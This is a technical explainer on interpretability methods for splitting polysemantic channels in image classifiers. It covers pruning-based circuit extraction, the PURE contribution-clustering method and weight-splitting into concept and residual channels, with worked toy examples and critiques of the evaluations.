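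Even with a clear result, an analyst would still have to decide which kind of difference matters. Someone labelling channels for human readers may want dogs and windmills listed separately, while someone tracing the computation needs to know that both activate the channel through the same circuit. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) describes the same conflict in language models, where outputs with similar meanings can come from different mechanisms, and outputs with different meanings can come from similar ones. The paper clusters on meaning and mechanism together because either alone can mislead.

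## Can the whole path behind each meaning be separated?

After sorting a channel's top-activating images into groups, an analyst looks for what produces the response to each group. Hamblin and colleagues trace the response back to the pixels by deleting as many of the network's connections as they can while keeping the channel's responses to a chosen set of images roughly the same. The remaining connections form a circuit for those images. For a channel with two meanings, they can repeat the process with each meaning's images.

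### Pruning down to one channel

Engineers call this kind of deletion pruning, and mostly use it to make networks faster. They usually retrain the network as they go, so that the remaining weights can make up for the lost ones. Hamblin and colleagues do not allow retraining. Write $f$ for the channel's response to an image, $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\bar\theta$ for the parameters after pruning. The problem is then

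$$\min_{\bar\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \bar\theta \rVert_0 \le \kappa, \quad \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\}.$$

Each parameter must either keep its original value or become zero, and at most $\kappa$ may stay nonzero. Retraining the parameters might imitate the channel better, but it wouldn't show how the original network computed the response.

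The pruning method removes whole kernels rather than single weights. A kernel connects one channel to another, so each remaining kernel is one line in a circuit diagram. Removing whole channels, which is usual when the goal is speed, would be too coarse for separating meanings, because a channel halfway through the network may contribute to both. Kernel pruning can keep such a channel while removing some of its inputs.

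Hamblin and colleagues give each kernel a saliency score, an estimate of how much the channel's response would change without it, and keep the kernels with the highest scores. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864.

### Scoring the kernels

They borrowed three scores from earlier work on pruning. ActGrad uses the kernel's output $a_{h,w}$ at each position of an $H \times W$ grid, before the layer adds the outputs of different kernels together:

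$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \left| a_{h,w} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right| .$$

This score is again the gradient times the activation, with absolute values so that strong inhibition also counts. Suppose $f$ is the channel's pre-activation at one position. For a kernel that feeds the channel directly, the gradient is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so the score is the size of the kernel's contribution divided by $HW$. For kernels further back, the signal passes through ReLUs before reaching the channel, so the score is only an estimate.

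SNIP does the same with the kernel's weights, of which there are $K_h \times K_w$:

$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{K_h K_w} \sum_{h,w} \left| w_{h,w} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{h,w}} \right| .$$

ActGrad and SNIP scores can disagree. The simplified window kernel from the car detector had weights (1, 0, −1), and an office block had windows of strength 2 in all three cells. The kernel's output is 0, so its ActGrad score is 0, but its SNIP score is (2 + 0 + 2)/3, or about 1.3. The ActGrad score is right for this image, because deleting the kernel would change nothing.

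Both scores treat each kernel as if it were the only one removed, but a kernel's importance may change once thousands of others are gone. FORCE therefore prunes in stages and recalculates SNIP on the remaining network each time. Hamblin and colleagues used ten stages, each removing the same proportion of the remaining kernels, so going from 12,864 kernels to 13 would mean removing about half at each stage. Errors can build up because each stage is matched to the previous one rather than to the original network.

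### How small the circuits get

They tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, and on a second AlexNet with extra training that pushed many kernels towards zero. In each network they chose 60 channels from the third convolutional layer onwards and scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet images. They pruned to 13 levels, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that lead to the channel, and correlated the pruned channel's activations with the originals. The three scores did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places, and all three beat keeping the kernels with the largest weights.

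A larger test covered all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of both AlexNets. In the specially trained one, every channel's correlation with the original stayed above 0.99 after half of its kernels were removed. This result is less impressive because the extra training had already brought 37% to 46% of the kernels in those layers close to zero. When fewer kernels were kept, the correlation varied widely between channels. Some channels still correlated well with the original when only 0.1% of kernels were kept, but about 81% of the circuits at that level had no unbroken path from the image to the channel. At 1%, about 6% of the circuits had no such path.

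Correlation is a lenient measure because it ignores scale. A circuit whose activations are all a tenth of the originals gets a perfect score, though the next layer would receive a much weaker signal. Hamblin and colleagues also measured correlation on the same 2,000 images they had used to choose the kernels. Andrade and Konkle (2025) used new images and a stricter test in a follow-up, *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*. They extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one per ImageNet class, and checked whether the network still classified images correctly when the circuit supplied that unit's value. After they removed roughly half the connections and adjusted one number per circuit, the output unit's bias, average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 47.5%.

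The smallest circuits are simple enough to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues reduced channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer to 13 kernels. The channel's optimised image looks complicated, but the strongest connections in the circuit mainly detect a magenta dot in the middle right of the patch.

### Terriers and metal cylinders

The scores depend on the images used to compute them, so an analyst can compute them using only the images for one meaning. To find a suitable channel, Hamblin and colleagues collected the image patches that produced each channel's 300 strongest activations, each from a different image, and recorded how every channel in the same layer responded to them. They then clustered these responses with HDBSCAN, a method that can also find no clusters. They chose channel 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of the specially trained AlexNet. The channel's top patches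 show terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

They computed ActGrad on the terrier patches alone and pruned to 70 levels, keeping between 50% and 0.5% of the kernels, then did the same for the cylinders. At each level they measured the average change in the channel's response, as a fraction of its original size. As the terrier circuit shrank, its responses to cylinders departed from the originals well before its responses to terriers did. The cylinder circuit showed the reverse. If a hidden visual feature common to terriers and cylinders drove the channel, a circuit that preserved one response should have preserved the other equally well. Images optimised for the two circuits also looked clearly different.

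As a control, they divided the patches at random into two halves, each containing both terriers and cylinders. The two resulting circuits preserved each other's images as well as their own and consisted largely of the same kernels. So the circuits in the main analysis separated because the patches were divided by meaning, not simply because there were two sets of images. The main analysis also worked on a second channel, which responds to monkey faces and written text.

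To see where the two circuits diverge, Hamblin and colleagues took the smallest version of each that kept the error below 0.15. For each layer, they divided the number of kernels the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them, a measure called intersection over union. The terrier and cylinder circuits used the same kernels in the first layer, which detects simple things such as edges, and diverged in the layers after that.

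Some of that first-layer overlap may come from the method. In 20 other channels of the same network, ActGrad circuits containing 10% of the kernels overall included almost the entire first layer, and two circuits that each include nearly all of a layer must overlap heavily. If each circuit holds a random fraction $p$ of a layer's kernels, the expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.90 for $p = 0.95$ but only 0.05 for $p = 0.1$. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of circuits in a vision transformer, corrects for this by dividing the shared part by the average circuit size. When Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer, the circuits kept 35% to 60% of the first layer. The rescaling preserved some channels better and others worse, so it doesn't settle how much of the early network the two meanings share.

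Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Circuits* that swapping a few images for similar ones can also change a circuit considerably. They ran circuit discovery on 1,000 random subsets of a class's images and kept only the channels that appeared almost every time. For the class "digital watch" in a ResNet, this removed channels that responded to hands and wrists. A terrier circuit might likewise contain channels for collars or grass. The control with random halves would not reveal them, because both halves contain terriers with collars.

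### A circle detector in parts

Hamblin and colleagues also split a channel that appears to have only one meaning, channel 53 in the fourth convolutional layer of AlexNet, which responds to concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations, which mostly excited the channel, and pruned the network to preserve the channel's response to one of them. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. A circuit for a second orientation behaved the same way, and the two circuits shared less than 10% of their kernels.

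Right-angled corners instead gave the channel negative pre-activations. Circuits pruned for individual corners preserved this inhibition. The channel seems to add up evidence for curves and subtract evidence for corners, which would help it tell circles from squares.

Low overlap between circuits seems to be weak evidence of polysemanticity, because separate circuits can carry a single meaning. Two arcs of a circle belong to the same concept, yet their circuits have almost nothing in common. The two pathways of the dog-head channel are another example.

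The corners suggest a gap in the terrier test. Suppose a kernel subtracts 3 from the channel whenever it detects a cat's face. Its output is zero on terrier images, so ActGrad gives it a score of zero and it is pruned among the first. On a picture of a cat, the terrier circuit's response could then be 3 higher than the full channel's. Hamblin and colleagues tested the terrier circuit on cylinders, but not on the many other things that the original channel ignores. The circuit may therefore be less specific to terriers than the channel was.

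### Back to the pixels or back one layer

Tracing the whole path helps most when the upstream channels are themselves polysemantic. If an upstream channel responds to both plain and furry boundaries, as InceptionV1's channel 376 does, a circuit traced further back could keep the kernels that detect fur and drop the rest, which clustering contributions one layer back can't do.

Separating the whole path gives up an exact decomposition. Bağcı and colleagues divide only the last set of weights, and their sub-units sum to the original activation. The terrier and cylinder circuits are approximations that share kernels, and their outputs are not guaranteed to add up to the channel's. An analyst also has to choose how much error to accept, which determines how large the circuits are.

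Separation may also be only partial. Andrade and Konkle compared the circuits for every pair of ImageNet classes and found that most were highly similar, although some were quite distinct. Part of this similarity is due to chance, since two random halves of a network have an overlap of about 0.33. Still, if whole classes share most of their path, two meanings of one channel may well share most of theirs and separate only in the later layers.

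### Later circuit discovery

Later methods automate the search for circuits in vision networks, but most look for the circuit behind a concept rather than trying to split a channel. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from a few example images. It scores each pair of channels in neighbouring layers by gradient times activation, picks a fixed number of channels per layer, and revises the choice until every layer contains the channels most strongly connected to those already chosen. Given 100 photographs of cars, the method recovered the window, wheel, car body and car channels of the InceptionV1 diagram, along with several more car channels.

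CLIP can recognise a red traffic light from its appearance or from the words "red traffic light" written on the image, so misleading text can fool it. In their most useful result, Rajaram and colleagues found the circuit for text and switched it off. This removed 6% of the connections in one layer and raised accuracy from 3% to 87% on pictures of traffic lights with the wrong colour written over them. But the method switches off whole channels, so it also removes any other meanings those channels have.

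Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, work in the other direction. They begin with channels that respond unusually strongly to a particular image and trace their influence forwards, which shows where a signal goes but not where it came from. To connect two channels, they require that switching off the earlier one noticeably lowers the later one, and that the two share enough top-activating images:

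$$S_{\text{SF}} = \frac{|\text{top images of both}|}{|\text{top images of the earlier channel}|} .$$

One picture of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. In ResNet-50, switching off the circuits for an image lowered the average class score from 17.17 to 6.41, while switching off the same number of channels outside those circuits lowered it only to 16.12.

The image requirement can lower the scores of valid connections into polysemantic channels. If half of a channel's top images show cars and half show dogs, a car channel feeding it can score at most 0.5, even if it supplies the entire car signal. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a strict threshold could remove valid connections for this reason, and they use the layer's average score as the cut-off. Their method also ignores negative influences, so it would miss the corner inhibition in the circle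 detector.

*NeurFlow* comes closest to splitting channels. In it, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) start from the output unit for one class and work backwards. For each channel they choose the 16 most important upstream channels, divide the channel's top 50 image patches into groups, and give each upstream channel a separate weight for every group. If $T_{ij}$ is the estimated contribution of upstream channel $i$ to the response on group $j$, the weight is

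$$w_{ij} = \frac{T_{ij}}{\sum_k |T_{kj}|} .$$

In the toy channel that responds to cars and dogs, the window channel would have a weight of 3/7 for the car and 0 for the dog, while the edge channel would have a weight of 1/7 for the car and 1/8 for the dog. Cao and colleagues then repeat the procedure on the upstream channels, so the circuit keeps the groups separate at every layer.

They checked their scores by removing upstream channels and measuring how much a channel's top patches changed. For single upstream channels, the correlation between score and change was above 0.6 in every layer they tested. However, this tested the overall scores, not the separate weights for each group. The method also divides every channel into at least two groups, even if the channel has only one meaning.

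The patches are also restricted to images that the network assigns to one class. For the class "bee", the groups included pink petals, green backgrounds and bees, which can help explain why the network mistakes some flowers for bees. But a circuit for a terrier class would contain few metal cylinders, so the channel's second meaning would hardly appear in it.

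## How does clustering upstream contributions produce virtual neurons?

The terrier and cylinder circuits extend back to the pixels, but Hamblin and colleagues had to sort the images by meaning before they could trace either one. Dreyer and colleagues designed PURE ("Purifying Representations") to do the sorting. It groups a channel's images by their upstream contributions, tracing back only one layer.

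### The algorithm

PURE starts with the 100 ImageNet images that activate a channel most strongly. For each image, it runs a partial backward pass, computing gradients from the channel only as far as the previous layer. It then multiplies each gradient by the corresponding upstream activation to get one number per upstream channel. These numbers form one contribution vector for each image.

K-means then divides these vectors into a fixed number of clusters, usually two. The average of the vectors in each cluster, called the centroid, defines one virtual neuron. To assign a new image to a virtual neuron, PURE computes the image's contribution vector and finds the nearest centroid.

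Suppose the two centroids are the contributions from the toy channel in the first section, (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1) for a car and (0, 0, 0, 4, 3, 1) for a dog. A new car with a fainter wheel might have the contributions (3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). This vector is a distance of 1 from the car centroid and 6 from the dog centroid, so PURE labels the activation "car".

Distance depends on the strength of a response as well as on which channels caused it. If every input in a dog image had a fifth of its earlier strength, the contributions would be (0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2), and the channel would still activate weakly, at 0.6. This vector is 4.08 from the dog centroid but only 3.95 from the car centroid, so PURE would label it "car", even though the windows, wheels and car bodies contributed nothing. Scaling all the vectors to the same length, as Bağcı and colleagues later did, prevents this. Dreyer and colleagues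 don't describe this step. Scaling probably matters little for a channel's top 100 images, which tend to have similar activations, but their experiments use only those images.

### From relevance propagation to gradient times activation

The contribution vectors come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. In a linear model, each input contributes its weight times its value. LRP extends this idea to deep networks by dividing the output among the units in the previous layer, then dividing each unit's share in the same way, and so on back to the image.

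Write $q_i$ for the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ for its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, $z_j$ for the pre-activation of unit $j$, and $R_j$ for the portion, or relevance, that unit $j$ has received. The basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}\, q_i}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

A unit that supplied half of a pre-activation therefore gets half of the relevance.

PURE begins at a single channel instead of the network's output, and takes one step back. There is only one $j$, and its relevance is the channel's activation $A$. If the pre-activation is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so $A = z$ and the rule becomes

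$$R_i = \frac{w_i q_i}{z}\, A = w_i q_i ,$$

which is the exact contribution. For the toy car, the window channel supplied 3 of a pre-activation of 6, so it gets half of 6, which is 3.

Gradient times activation also equals $w_i q_i$ in this case, as the first section explained, so PURE uses it as a shortcut.

Versions of LRP differ in how they treat the bias. The six contributions for the toy car add up to 7, and the bias of −1 brings the activation down to 6. In the version that *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) analyses, $z_j$ includes the bias, which can then receive some of the relevance. If $z_j$ leaves out the bias, the window channel gets 3/7 of 6, or about 2.6, and the six relevances add up to 6. Every entry shrinks by the same factor, 6/7, so the vector still points in the same direction.

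The two methods also agree over longer paths. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives a short proof for linear layers. Suppose that relevance already equals gradient times value at one layer, so that $R_j = g_j z_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient. Substituting this into the rule gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}\, q_i}{z_j}\, g_j z_j = q_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j .$$

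The $z_j$ cancels, and by the chain rule the last sum is the gradient for unit $i$. Relevance therefore equals gradient times value in the previous layer too. Computing gradient times activation also avoids dividing by $z_j$, which is unstable when $z_j$ is close to zero. LRP software usually adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, which slightly distorts the result.

The nonlinear functions between layers could break this agreement. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that LRP amounts to a gradient calculation that replaces each nonlinear function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. For tanh, an input of 2 gives a ratio of 0.48 but a slope of 0.07. The shortcut therefore suits ResNets, which use ReLUs,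 better than networks with curved nonlinearities.

Dreyer and colleagues do not discuss a complication in ResNets. Each ResNet block contains several convolutions, and a shortcut adds the block's input to the output of its last convolution before the final ReLU. Contributions through that convolution alone are exact, but they leave out what the shortcut adds.

### Clustering the activations of the whole layer

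Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with an earlier approach from *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, which clusters the activations of every channel in the layer under study. O'Mahony and colleagues applied it to a layer near the end of Inception V3, another image classifier. They took the 100 images that activated one channel most and represented each image by the average activation of each of the layer's 2,048 channels over the whole image. They used a distance threshold to choose the number of clusters, ran k-means, and removed outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images. For the channel that responds to apples and sports, this removed the few net-like patterns.

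The average of each remaining cluster, scaled to length 1, is a "concept vector", a direction in the space of the layer's activations. Eight people, three of them experts, tried to pick out the image that came from a different concept vector than the rest, and succeeded every time. They also agreed with 97% of the labels proposed for the concepts. The test was small, with four odd-one-out questions and six about labels.

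O'Mahony and colleagues also found that the images in a cluster had much larger projections onto their concept vector than onto the original channel's axis. This is little evidence that the clusters are meaningful, because the average projection is always largest in the direction of the cluster's own average, even if the images have nothing in common.

Activations describe everything that the layer detects in a picture, whether or not it affects the channel under study. Channel 1028, the one that responds to vegetation on the horizon, shows why this is a problem, because the aeroplanes and boats in its images affect the activations too. (The example appears to come from ResNet-101; in ResNet-50, channel 1028 responds to human arms.)

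Suppose four detectors respond to greenery, horizons, aeroplanes and boats. Their activations are (3, 2, 6, 0) for a photograph with an aeroplane and (3, 2, 0, 6) for one with a boat. The distance between these is √72, about 8.5, so clustering the activations might separate the aeroplanes from the boats. If the vegetation channel has a weight of 1 on the first two detectors and 0 on the others, multiplying the activations by the weights gives contributions of (3, 2, 0, 0) for both photographs, and the distance is zero. For simplicity, the example uses the same detectors for both methods, but PURE uses those one layer further back. Real weights are also seldom exactly zero, so the aeroplane would still affect the contributions somewhat.

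### Testing contributions against activations

Dreyer and colleagues clustered each channel's top 100 images by upstream contributions and, for comparison, by activations, using the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They then used CLIP to measure how far apart the cropped images were within and between clusters. As a reference, they also clustered the crops using DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. In ResNet-101, contributions separated the images better than activations did, and almost as well as DINOv2. Contributions also did better than activations in the other two networks, and with three, four or five clusters instead of two.

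Using more clusters reduced the distances within clusters, as expected, but often reduced the distances between them too. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that most channels have one meaning. Suppose a channel has two tight, equally large groups of images at a distance of 1. If a third cluster splits one group into halves that are 0.1 apart, the average distance between images in different clusters falls from 1 to 0.82. If a channel has only one group, using two clusters already splits it.

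If most channels have one meaning, methods can raise their test scores by dividing a single meaning by appearance. Averages over all channels don't show how much PURE helps with the few hundred channels that most need splitting.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared contributions with activations without using k-means. For each of the 1,225 pairs among a channel's top 50 images, they measured the CLIP distance, the distance between the contribution vectors and the distance between the activations. In all three networks, the contribution distances correlated more strongly with the CLIP distances than the activation distances did. This suggests that contributions are a better measure of similarity than activations, and that their advantage isn't just a result of the clustering method.

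The size of the improvement is less clear, because CLIP and DINOv2 saw cropped images, while the activations came from full photographs that still contained the aeroplanes and boats. Computing the activations on the crops would show how much of the gap comes from irrelevant background. The baseline also used plain k-means, without the outlier removal that O'Mahony and colleagues included.

PURE also differs from the baseline in two ways: it uses the previous layer's activations, and it multiplies them by the channel's weights. Clustering those activations without the weights would separate the two effects. The reasoning behind PURE implies that the weights should matter most, because they remove activations that don't affect the channel, but the published comparison can't confirm this.

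### Successes and failures

PURE separates the printed letters from the orcas in channel 1381 of ResNet-50, one of its clearest successes. It also separates badgers from hot dogs with ketchup and mustard in channel 915, and pairs of dogs from birds' wings in channel 916. Dreyer and colleagues chose these examples because their contribution vectors formed well-separated clusters, so they don't show how often PURE works.

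The PURE paper examined five randomly picked channels and judged three of them to be polysemantic. Its method separated the images well for two of these, channels 310 and 1657, but not for channel 141, whose three apparent meanings did not fit into two clusters.

PURE also produces two virtual neurons for channels that respond to a single concept. For channel 1, which responds to chains, and channel 160, which responds to seashores, the two groups of images show much the same thing. An analyst therefore has to check how far apart the clusters are before treating them as separate meanings. For another channel, PURE separates white spots on dark round objects from white spots on birds' wings, which could be two meanings or one.

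PURE can also fail when many of a channel's images come from one class. Channel 614 responds strongly to lacewings (an insect), and channel 1055 to buckeyes (a nut). The contribution vectors of images from the dominant class are very close together, and the resulting clusters do not match the groups that CLIP finds.

Part of the cause may be that k-means minimises the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres, which can favour a large, tight group. For example, 90 lacewing images might lie at position 0 on a line, with five other images of the same meaning at 3 and five images of a different meaning at 7. The images at 3 are closer to the lacewings, but grouping them with the lacewings gives a total squared distance of about 42.6, against 40 for grouping them with the images at 7. The total is therefore lowest with all the lacewings in one cluster and everything else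 in the other. If the three groups were the same size, joining the first two would give the lowest total.

Clustering by activations fails on the same two channels. It also fails on channel 143, where custard apples dominate, and channel 385, where Japanese paper screens do. It has the opposite problem with channel 1147, where most images come from different classes, so their activations are all dissimilar and the clusters are noisy.

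CLIP may sometimes be wrong when it disagrees with PURE, as the dogs and toy windmills in channel 271 suggested. The lacewings and buckeyes look more like real failures of PURE, because the clusters in those cases reflect which class supplied most of the images.

### Later work by the same group

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, where Dreyer and colleagues developed PURE, have since reused parts of it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* revised the polysemanticity score but analysed whole channels rather than virtual neurons, so polysemantic channels remained an obstacle. In the image classifier VGG-16, for example, channels with several roles were harder to match to text descriptions.

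In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features to CLIP instead of splitting its channels. They still used gradient times activation, but to estimate how much each feature affected the match between an image and a text. To test the estimates, they switched off features in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the match weakened. Gradient times activation scored 16.8, where lower is better, while a random order scored between 25 and 26. This supports using gradient times activation beyond a single linear step, since CLIP rescales its activations between these features and the output.

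*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to PURE, although it works on language models. Its method, CircuitLens, splits the features of transcoders, sparse models that imitate part of a language model's layer. For each text that activates a feature, CircuitLens lists the upstream features and attention heads (the parts that move information between words) that contributed most. It then compares two lists by intersection over union, the measure Hamblin and colleagues used for their circuits. In the toy channel, the lists for the car and the dog contain six channels between them and share only the edge channel, so their similarity is 1/6. A weak response has the same list as a strong one if the same channels contribute most, which avoids the problem of the faint dog.

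CircuitLens also samples texts from the full range of a feature's activations, because the strongest examples may show only its dominant meaning. In PURE, by contrast, a meaning absent from a channel's top 100 images can't form a cluster.

In the language model Gemma-2-2B, features had an average of 1.05 clusters in layer 0, the first layer, and 4.5 in layer 7. Some clusters seem to be parts of a larger circuit, so the number of clusters is not a reliable count of a feature's meanings. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that better settings might stop the method from splitting features too finely.

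### A label without weights

A virtual neuron has no weights or activation of its own, so PURE can only label the channel's activation as a whole. Suppose a car and a dog overlap in an image, and the toy channel receives the contributions (3, 2, 1, 4, 3, 1). This vector is closer to the dog centroid, so PURE labels the whole activation of 13 "dog", even though the window, wheel and car body channels contributed 6.

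Suppressing one meaning has the same problem. Setting the channel to zero whenever the label is "dog" would also remove the evidence for the car in this image, and setting it to zero only when the label is "car" would leave that evidence in place.

Feature visualisation can be applied directly to concept vectors, although Bağcı and colleagues call both PURE and concept vectors "virtual" and say that it can't be applied directly to either. O'Mahony and colleagues optimised images for the two directions they found for the apple and sports channel, and got round shapes with a hollow for the stem and large green areas like sports pitches. But because a concept vector combines all 2,048 channels in the layer, these images show what the layer as a whole represents, not which part of one channel responds to apples.

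Multiplying each entry of the car centroid in the toy example by the channel's corresponding original weight gives a new unit with weights (6, 4, 1, 0, 0, 1). This unit outputs 15 for the original car image and 1 for the dog image, so an analyst could optimise an image for it. The same calculation for the dog centroid gives (0, 0, 0, 8, 4.5, 1). However, the two sets of weights do not add up to the original (2, 2, 1, 2, 1.5, 1), so replacing the channel with these two units would change the signal that later layers receive.

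## Can the split be written into the weights without changing the output?

To split a channel without changing the signal that later layers receive, Hesse and colleagues replace it with three new channels, made by copying its weights and deleting some of them. Two of the new channels each respond to one concept, and the third, the residual, corrects for whatever the other two have in common.

### Three channels in place of one

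Hesse and colleagues start with a channel that has passed their test for polysemanticity and the two classes that revealed its two meanings. They insert an extra layer just before the one that contains the channel. The extra layer starts as a copy of that layer, with the same incoming weights, except that two concept channels and a residual channel replace the one under study. A layer of 2,048 channels therefore gets an extra layer of 2,050. The three new channels all feed the original channel, the concept channels with a weight of 1 and the residual with a weight of −1. Every other channel in the extra layer passes its value unchanged to its counterpart in the original layer.

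All three begin with the full set of incoming weights. A rule then decides which connections each one loses. Write $\bar c_{1,i}$ and $\bar c_{2,i}$ for upstream channel $i$'s average contributions on the training images of the two classes. The channel for concept 1 loses its connection to $i$ if

$$\rho\, \bar c_{2,i} > \bar c_{1,i},$$

where the margin $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The channel for concept 2 loses the connection if $\rho\, \bar c_{1,i} > \bar c_{2,i}$. The residual loses every connection that either concept channel has lost, so it keeps only those that both still have.

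With $\rho = 0.5$ and positive contributions, an upstream channel must contribute more than twice as much to one class as to the other before the rule assigns it to that class alone. With $\rho = 1$, any difference is enough. With $\rho = 0$, the rule deletes nothing and both concept channels are copies of the original.

In the toy channel, the upstream channels for windows, wheels and car bodies contribute only to the car image, and those for snouts and fur only to the dog image, so any margin above zero separates them. The upstream channel for plain edges contributes 1 to each image, so both concept channels keep it.

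| | Original | Car channel | Dog channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| window weight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| wheel weight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| car body weight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| snout weight | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| fur weight | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| edge weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bias | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| output, car image | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| output, dog image | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The car and dog channels each reproduce the original channel's response to their own image and output zero for the other. For the image in which a car and a dog overlap, they output 6 and 7, which add up to the original 13.

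Hesse and colleagues describe what happens to the weights but not to the bias. In the table, all three channels have the original bias, which preserves the total because −1 + (−1) − (−1) = −1. Other choices would also preserve it, such as keeping the bias only in the car channel. The car image would then give 6, 1 and 1, and the total would still be 6, but the dog channel would seem to respond slightly to cars. In ResNet-50, the convolution has no bias. The constant comes from the batch normalisation that follows, so anyone who splits the channel before that step has no bias to divide.

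### The proof and its condition

Let $A$ be the set of upstream channels that the rule assigns to concept 1 alone, $B$ the set that it assigns to concept 2 alone, and $S$ the shared remainder. If $c_i$ is the contribution of upstream channel $i$ on any image, the pre-activations of the three new channels are

$$z_1 = b + \sum_{A} c_i + \sum_{S} c_i, \qquad z_2 = b + \sum_{B} c_i + \sum_{S} c_i, \qquad z_R = b + \sum_{S} c_i .$$

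Adding the first two counts the bias and the shared contributions twice, and subtracting the third removes the extra copy:

$$z_1 + z_2 - z_R = b + \sum_{A} c_i + \sum_{B} c_i + \sum_{S} c_i = z .$$

This holds for every image, including images from classes that weren't used to make the split. It holds even if the rule assigned the connections badly, since a random division into $A$, $B$ and $S$ would also preserve the output.

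The proof requires that no upstream channel belongs to both $A$ and $B$. Positive contributions always meet this condition, because two positive numbers can't each be smaller than a fraction of the other. With negative contributions, the published rule can put a channel in both sets. Suppose the toy channel has a seventh input, a water detector with a weight of −1, and water appears with strength 1 in both images. The detector contributes −1 in each image, which lowers the original pre-activations to 5 and 6. With $\rho = 0.5$, the rule compares −0.5 with −1 and removes the water connection from the car channel, then from the dog channel for the same reason. The residual also lacks this connection, so the inhibition disappears and the total goes back to 6 and 7.

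An implementation can avoid this by treating any connection that meets both conditions as shared. It can also compare the absolute values of the contributions, as Bağcı and colleagues do in their later method. With $\rho = 1$ the problem can't arise, since two numbers can't each be larger than the other.

### Adding before the ReLU

The three values must be combined before the ReLU. Suppose the window detector is at 0.75, the snout detector is at 0.2, and the other upstream channels are at zero. The original pre-activation is 1.5 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.9. The car channel gives 0.5, the dog channel −0.6 and the residual −1. Subtracting the residual from the sum of the other two gives 0.5 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.9, the same as the original. If each value passed through its own ReLU first, the negative values would become zero and the total would be 0.5.

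Hesse and colleagues don't say where they apply the nonlinearity, but some of their reported activations are negative, which would be impossible after a ReLU. The concept channels are therefore linear sums that can be negative, unlike ordinary channels in the network, and later layers never receive them separately.

Switching off a concept channel also removes the shared contributions and the bias. Without the car channel, the network computes $z_2 - z_R$, which equals the sum over $B$ alone. For the original dog image this makes no difference, because the edge contribution of 1 and the bias of −1 cancel. If the edges in that image had strength 3, the original network would give 9, but the network without the car channel would give 7. To remove only the evidence for cars, one must also switch off the residual, which leaves $z_2$, or 9.

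### Choosing the margin

A small margin leaves many shared connections, so both concept channels may respond to both classes. A large margin separates them more aggressively. Hesse and colleagues choose $\rho$ automatically by trying different values and keeping the one that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|X_1|}\sum_{x \in X_1} \frac{\sum_p |z_1(x,p)|}{\sum_p |z_2(x,p)|} \; + \; \frac{1}{|X_2|}\sum_{x \in X_2} \frac{\sum_p |z_2(x,p)|}{\sum_p |z_1(x,p)|} .$$

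$X_1$ and $X_2$ are the training images of the two classes, and $p$ runs over the positions in the image. The score is high when each concept channel responds much more strongly than the other to its own class. With one image per class, if the two channels gave 6 and 1 on the class 1 image and 2 and 7 on the class 2 image, the score would be 6/1 + 7/2 = 9.5.

An average of ratios can depend heavily on a few images. If 99 images have a ratio of 5, and on one more the wrong channel's activation is 0.01 and the other's is 6, that image's ratio of 600 raises the average from 5 to about 11. A median, or the ratio of the two channels' total activations, would be less sensitive to such outliers.

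### Clocks and cauliflowers

Hesse and colleagues tested the method on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. They divided the channels using the training images and evaluated the result on the validation images, which the network had not been trained on.

Their main example is channel 1660, the clock and cauliflower channel. After splitting it, they plotted how often the original channel and the two concept channels reached each level of activation. On clock images, the first concept channel's distribution nearly matched the original's, while the second channel was mostly inactive. The reverse was true on cauliflower images. This separation wasn't guaranteed, because the two classes' average contributions had a similarity of 0.47.

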